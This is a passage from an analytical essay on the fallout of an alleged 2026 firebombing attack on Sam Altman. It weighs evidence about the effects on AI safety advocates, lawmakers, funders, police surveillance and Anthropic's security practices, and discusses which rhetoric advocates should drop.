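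No published poll seems to have measured trust in AI safety groups both before and after April. Such a poll would be hard to run because so few people know the groups. If 5% of adults had heard of PauseAI, a poll of 1,000 people would include only about 50 of them, and trust would have to fall by at least about 20 percentage points between two such polls for the change to be distinguishable from chance. Asking about "people who warn that AI could end humanity" would be easier, since respondents wouldn't need to know any group by name.

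Zvi Mowshowitz's April 2026 post *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* describes Instagram commenters who cheered the attack on Altman and encouraged another. He thought they had no connection with AI safety and found their reaction the scariest of all. These commenters aren't a representative sample of the public, but Robert Pape, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, has tracked a growing number of Americans who tolerate violence against officials or companies. Such people presumably wouldn't think less of a movement because of a firebombing.

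### Lawmakers and the word "doomer"

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* reports that two days after the attack, the White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan wrote that "doomers" should take a serious look at what they had "helped incite". San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, asked the country to reflect on the "often incendiary rhetoric" in discussions of AI. Neither votes on AI bills. Krishnan's administration had also been fighting state AI laws since 2025, so his remark shows an opponent making use of the attack and is not evidence that a supporter changed sides.

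A legislator abandoning a safety bill and giving the attack as the reason would be much better evidence, but neither the Inquirer's article nor Mowshowitz's post names one who did.

Illinois enacted its AI safety law on 6 July, less than three months after the firebombing and against the administration's wishes, so the attack didn't make safety legislation impossible. It may still have done harm, because without it Illinois might have passed a stricter law, or another state might have passed a safety law too. New York's law isn't evidence either way, because the governor signed the final version two weeks before the attack.

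The word "doomer" predates the attack, and its users mostly accuse advocates of something other than violence. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump call the AI safety community "doomers" and accuse it of holding back American progress and promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. (Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.) David Sacks, who has started his own super PAC, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of AI.

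The accusation about Anthropic has some basis, because some of the movement's most influential donors were early investors in the company. But a voter who hears the label "doomer" can't tell whether it refers to someone who wants an annual audit, someone who wants a worldwide ban, or someone who has thrown a petrol bomb. This confusion could make one man's attack a problem for everyone else the label covers, though nobody has shown that the super PACs' messages have had this effect.

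Money may also have damaged advocates' standing with lawmakers. Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit concerned with fairness and accountability, thinks large donations to the opposing camps have polarised the field. She says policymakers now either embrace AI safety or, like the Trump administration, resist it. If she's right, some politicians would have stopped listening to safety advocates even without the attack on Altman.

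### Companies and funders

On the day of the attack, Altman wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and that he welcomed good-faith criticism, but he also asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, was harsher and blamed the attack on incendiary language from "doomers".

Companies kept working with researchers who worry about catastrophe. That summer OpenAI let METR and Redwood staff investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and in September Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators much greater access. The companies don't seem to have blamed the whole field for what one man allegedly did.

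These researchers don't block doors, however, and protest groups may have fared worse. It would be hard to tell, because their relations with the companies were already poor. A PauseAI volunteer complained in 2025 that it was difficult to get to talk to staff at frontier developers. OpenAI had also been hostile to some advocates of legislation. According to Platformer, the company sent a sheriff with a subpoena to the home of a nonprofit advocate for California's SB 53, as part of an inquiry into whether Elon Musk was influencing nonprofits.

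There is even less evidence about funders. Since 2025, the Future of Life Institute, PauseAI's largest funder, has paid for 30 projects that explain AI safety to the public. After the attack, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the institute's application form included plans to spend $100,000 a month. So at least one important donor doesn't seem to have lost interest in public campaigning. Others may have quietly turned protest groups down, but many institutional donors were already reluctant to fund advocacy in 2025. Grant records for the same groups in 2025 and 2027 would help, particularly if donors explained their refusals.

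Well-known people also risk their reputations when they publicly endorse a cause. Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders endorsed a declaration on keeping humans in charge and holding AI companies accountable, and the institute's Ben Cumming boasted that they were all "fighting for the same thing". Some may have signed before the attack, and they don't necessarily share the fear of extinction.

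### The police

Police were watching critics of AI before anyone attacked Altman. On 4 December 2025, a fusion centre in the Philadelphia Police Department, where local, state and federal agencies share intelligence, sent other agencies a bulletin warning that violent extremists were "likely interested in targeting" AI data centres. Sledge and Biddle (2026) published the bulletin in *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI*.

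The analysts' evidence was thin. It included an internet user who wanted to "burn down" data centres, a Facebook meme, and references to a fictional revolt against thinking machines in the novel *Dune*. The analysts had "medium confidence" in the threat but admitted that they had no specific information about plans to attack data centres near Philadelphia. They also listed "disruptive First Amendment activity" as a sign of danger, although the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech and peaceful protest.

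Eric Gripp, a police spokesman, said such assessments aren't meant to treat lawful activity as criminal, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly police said anti-AI posts on social media suggest data centers could ...* (2026). Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer, called the bulletin an attempt to demonise local opposition. Gripp's assurance is less convincing because the analysts included lawful protest in their list of warning signs.

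Wired later obtained more than 1,000 pages of reports on "anti-tech extremism" from the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and fusion centres. Information for Practice's *US Law Enforcement Warns of 'Anti-Tech Extremism' as AI Hatred Grows* quotes Wired as saying that this effort followed a memorandum on domestic terrorism that Trump signed in September 2025. The attack may have made officers more suspicious, but it can't have started the policy, which was already under way.

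Some suspicion is reasonable. By April, the Bridging Divides Initiative at Princeton University, which tracks political violence, had counted at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policies or data centres. Agencies have also investigated campaigners with much less cause. In 2010 Pennsylvania's governor, Ed Rendell, apologised after the state's homeland security office paid a private firm for reports on groups that included opponents of fracking.

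Police could soon have more reason to share information with AI companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants the government to classify AI as critical infrastructure, like dams and hospitals, because so many essential services now depend on it. Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, cites unnamed sources who say the main effect would be more surveillance of individual critics. They were predicting the effect of a rule the government hadn't yet adopted. Boguslaw also presents the proposal as the work of AI industry groups, though Americans for Responsible Innovation has campaigned for regulation of AI companies.

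### Does Anthropic monitor activists?

In September 2026 Boguslaw reported that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists and taking a "pre-crime" approach to threats. The evidence supports part of this account.

Anthropic watches for protests near its executives. In a 2025 podcast, Keon Ellison, who manages the company's security operations centre, described an executive's trip to a large city. Samdesk, which sells risk alerts, warned Anthropic an hour in advance that protesters had moved their demonstration forward, and the security team took the executive into the hotel through a service entrance. Ellison's account doesn't describe any investigation of the protesters.

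The other evidence is more worrying for activists. In August 2026 Anthropic advertised for an intelligence specialist to "identify, assess, track, and investigate" threats, and listed activism alongside terrorism and crime. The company also told The Wall Street Journal that it follows "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process". Activists could reasonably ask what counts as concerning. The advert suggests that Anthropic sees activism as a possible security problem, but it doesn't show that the company keeps files on people who merely criticise it.

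Boguslaw chose the word "pre-crime", which comes from science fiction. An Anthropic security manager had spoken of making the work "predictive and preventative", a common description of corporate security departments' aims. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* (2026) used "pre-crime" in its headline, where readers could easily mistake it for the company's own word.

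Both articles also describe a user whom Anthropic reported to San Francisco police after he told Claude that he had bought a rifle and had Dario Amodei "in his sights". He later said he was joking, and nobody charged him. Reporting a threat to shoot a named person is not really surveillance of dissent. But Anthropic refused to show the police his messages, citing its own policy, which made it harder for them to judge whether he was serious.

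Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, sympathised with the company because it could be liable if it kept quiet and someone then committed a crime. But he expected AI companies to report more harmless people as they become "more hated". If he's right, reports to the police could rise even if the number of dangerous people didn't, so they would be a poor measure of how violent AI's critics are.

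Anthropic didn't respond to Boguslaw's request for comment, but according to a Turkish summary of his report, *Yapay Zekâ Devinden Tartışma Yaratan Hamle* (Ulaş, 2026), the company denied the claims. The podcast predates the attack on Altman, and Common Dreams dates the call to the police to 2025, so neither can be a reaction to the attack, though the job advert might be.

### Who spread the fear?

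If warnings of extinction incite violence, AI executives have incited it too. Platformer's Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, pointed out that Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2014, Elon Musk had compared building AI to summoning a demon. Newton found it strange for Altman to ask for calm after a decade of such warnings, especially while OpenAI lobbied against laws that might have reassured people.

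Executives and campaigners both frighten people when they warn that AI is dangerous. But executives typically add that their own companies will handle it carefully, while campaigners hold the executives responsible and say that somebody must stop them.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised the AI safety movement, argues that warnings of imminent extinction radicalise anxious young people. Daniel Moreno-Gama, the 20-year-old whom prosecutors accuse of the firebombing, fits that description. *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) reports a nearly opposite explanation, that people become desperate when they keep hearing that AI is inevitable and will disrupt their lives. Amodei thinks, and has an obvious interest in thinking, that the public dislikes AI mainly because it distrusts companies and governments, not because he and others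 have warned about the risks.

Mowshowitz adds that political violence has increased over many issues and against both American parties, so the general rise can't be due to AI. But that rise doesn't explain why this man allegedly chose Altman.

Mauro Lubrano's warning against lumping regulation campaigns together with extremism is compatible with Weiss-Blatt's view, because an entirely peaceful group can still frighten a stranger into violence. His distinction matters for how the authorities respond, since police who miss it will spend their time on peaceful campaigners, such as people who write to their senators.

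PauseAI argues that an organised movement protects against violence by giving frightened people a peaceful way to act. Newton similarly argues that people are less likely to attack AI companies if they think they can restrain them by voting. Mowshowitz disliked PauseAI's claim to be "that peaceful path", which he thought could inflame the situation for little benefit. He may have heard a hint of a threat in it, as if violence would follow unless people supported PauseAI, but the claim could be true even if it sounds like a threat.

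Agustín Covarrubias of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, didn't think it was appropriate to blame the AI safety community. But he said people can misread arguments about such high stakes as justifying extreme action, so preventing radicalisation has to be a continuing effort.

### Words to drop and warnings to keep

Mowshowitz believes AI will probably kill everyone if development continues as it is, and he thinks nearly all prominent people who share this fear have condemned violence clearly and for years. He still asks advocates to drop several expressions, even where they consider them accurate:

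- calling people "evil" or "murderers", and above all "mass murderer" or "child murderer";
- saying "what did you expect" after an attack;
- saying that AI companies "brought this on themselves";
- calling violence the "inevitable result" of a failure to stop them.

He also objects to constantly yelling at opponents or accusing them of bad faith, which he thinks persuades neither them nor anyone watching.

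He wants advocates to keep saying what they think will happen. If they believe it, they may call the creation of minds more powerful than humans an existential threat, give their probability of doom, or say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die. He accepts that last statement because it is a claim about cause and effect, but he rejects "anyone trying to build it is a mass murderer" because that is a claim about guilt.

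Someone who believes that building superintelligence will kill everyone may well conclude that the builders are guilty of something. But "murderer" usually suggests someone who means to kill, even though American law can also treat extreme recklessness as murder. An executive who wrongly thinks he can make AI safe doesn't mean to kill anyone, so calling him a murderer is likely to mislead people as well as anger them, which is another reason to stop using the word.

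Mowshowitz's rule might not have made any difference to Moreno-Gama. A Substack account in Moreno-Gama's name had discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its title is one of the warnings Mowshowitz would keep. Writing about the book doesn't show that it drove him to violence, but it is some reason to doubt that more care with insults would have prevented the attack.

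Some critics want advocates to stop warning that AI could end humanity. After the attack, the policy commentator Shoshana Weissmann wrote that people who promote this idea were contributing to such behaviour and had to stop. Mowshowitz objects that she gave no argument about whether the idea is true. If it's false, advocates should stop for that reason, but if it's true, keeping quiet would leave everyone exposed to a much greater danger than a petrol bomb.

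Mowshowitz holds the other side to the same standard. An investor called for violence against the AI researcher Gary Marcus, and some enthusiasts call anyone who delays AI a murderer because AI might cure diseases. Mowshowitz thought the most irresponsible reaction came from The San Francisco Standard, which printed Altman's address in an article about a possible second attack on his home.

### How to test the explanations

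Moreno-Gama's writing could show whether AI safety groups frightened him or attracted him because he was already frightened. If he had expressed the same fears before he joined PauseAI's chat server, the group probably had less influence on him. If he expressed those fears only after joining, and in the group's phrases, Weiss-Blatt's explanation would be more plausible. His lawyers' evidence about his mental health is also relevant.

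Even a complete account of him would be little evidence of how often warnings lead to violence. The trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary about the danger, has 5.8 million views on YouTube, and hardly any of those viewers can have attacked anyone. Counting attacks won't help much while they remain so rare. Suppose that attacks would happen once a year on average if nobody warned about extinction. Two or more would then happen by chance in about 26% of years, so a year with two attacks would be weak evidence that warnings had made them more frequent.

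An experiment could test Mowshowitz's distinction more directly. Researchers could show one group a warning about cause and effect, a second group the same warning with an accusation of murder, and a third group an unrelated article. They would then ask everyone how acceptable it is to attack an AI executive and whether they support an AI safety law. Approving of violence is very different from committing it. Still, if the accusation increased approval of violence without increasing support for the law, advocates would have no good reason to make that accusation.

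PauseAI's claim is harder to test because people who join a peaceful group probably differ from those who don't. The known cases don't settle it. Sam Kirchner had years of organised protest as an outlet and still allegedly threatened to murder people, while Moreno-Gama never took part in a campaign, so PauseAI can say he never tried peaceful activism. A group with more applicants than places could choose at random who joins first, then compare the new members' distress and tolerance of violence with those of people still waiting. It would have to offer the people on the waiting list some support in the meantime, since it expects them to be at risk.
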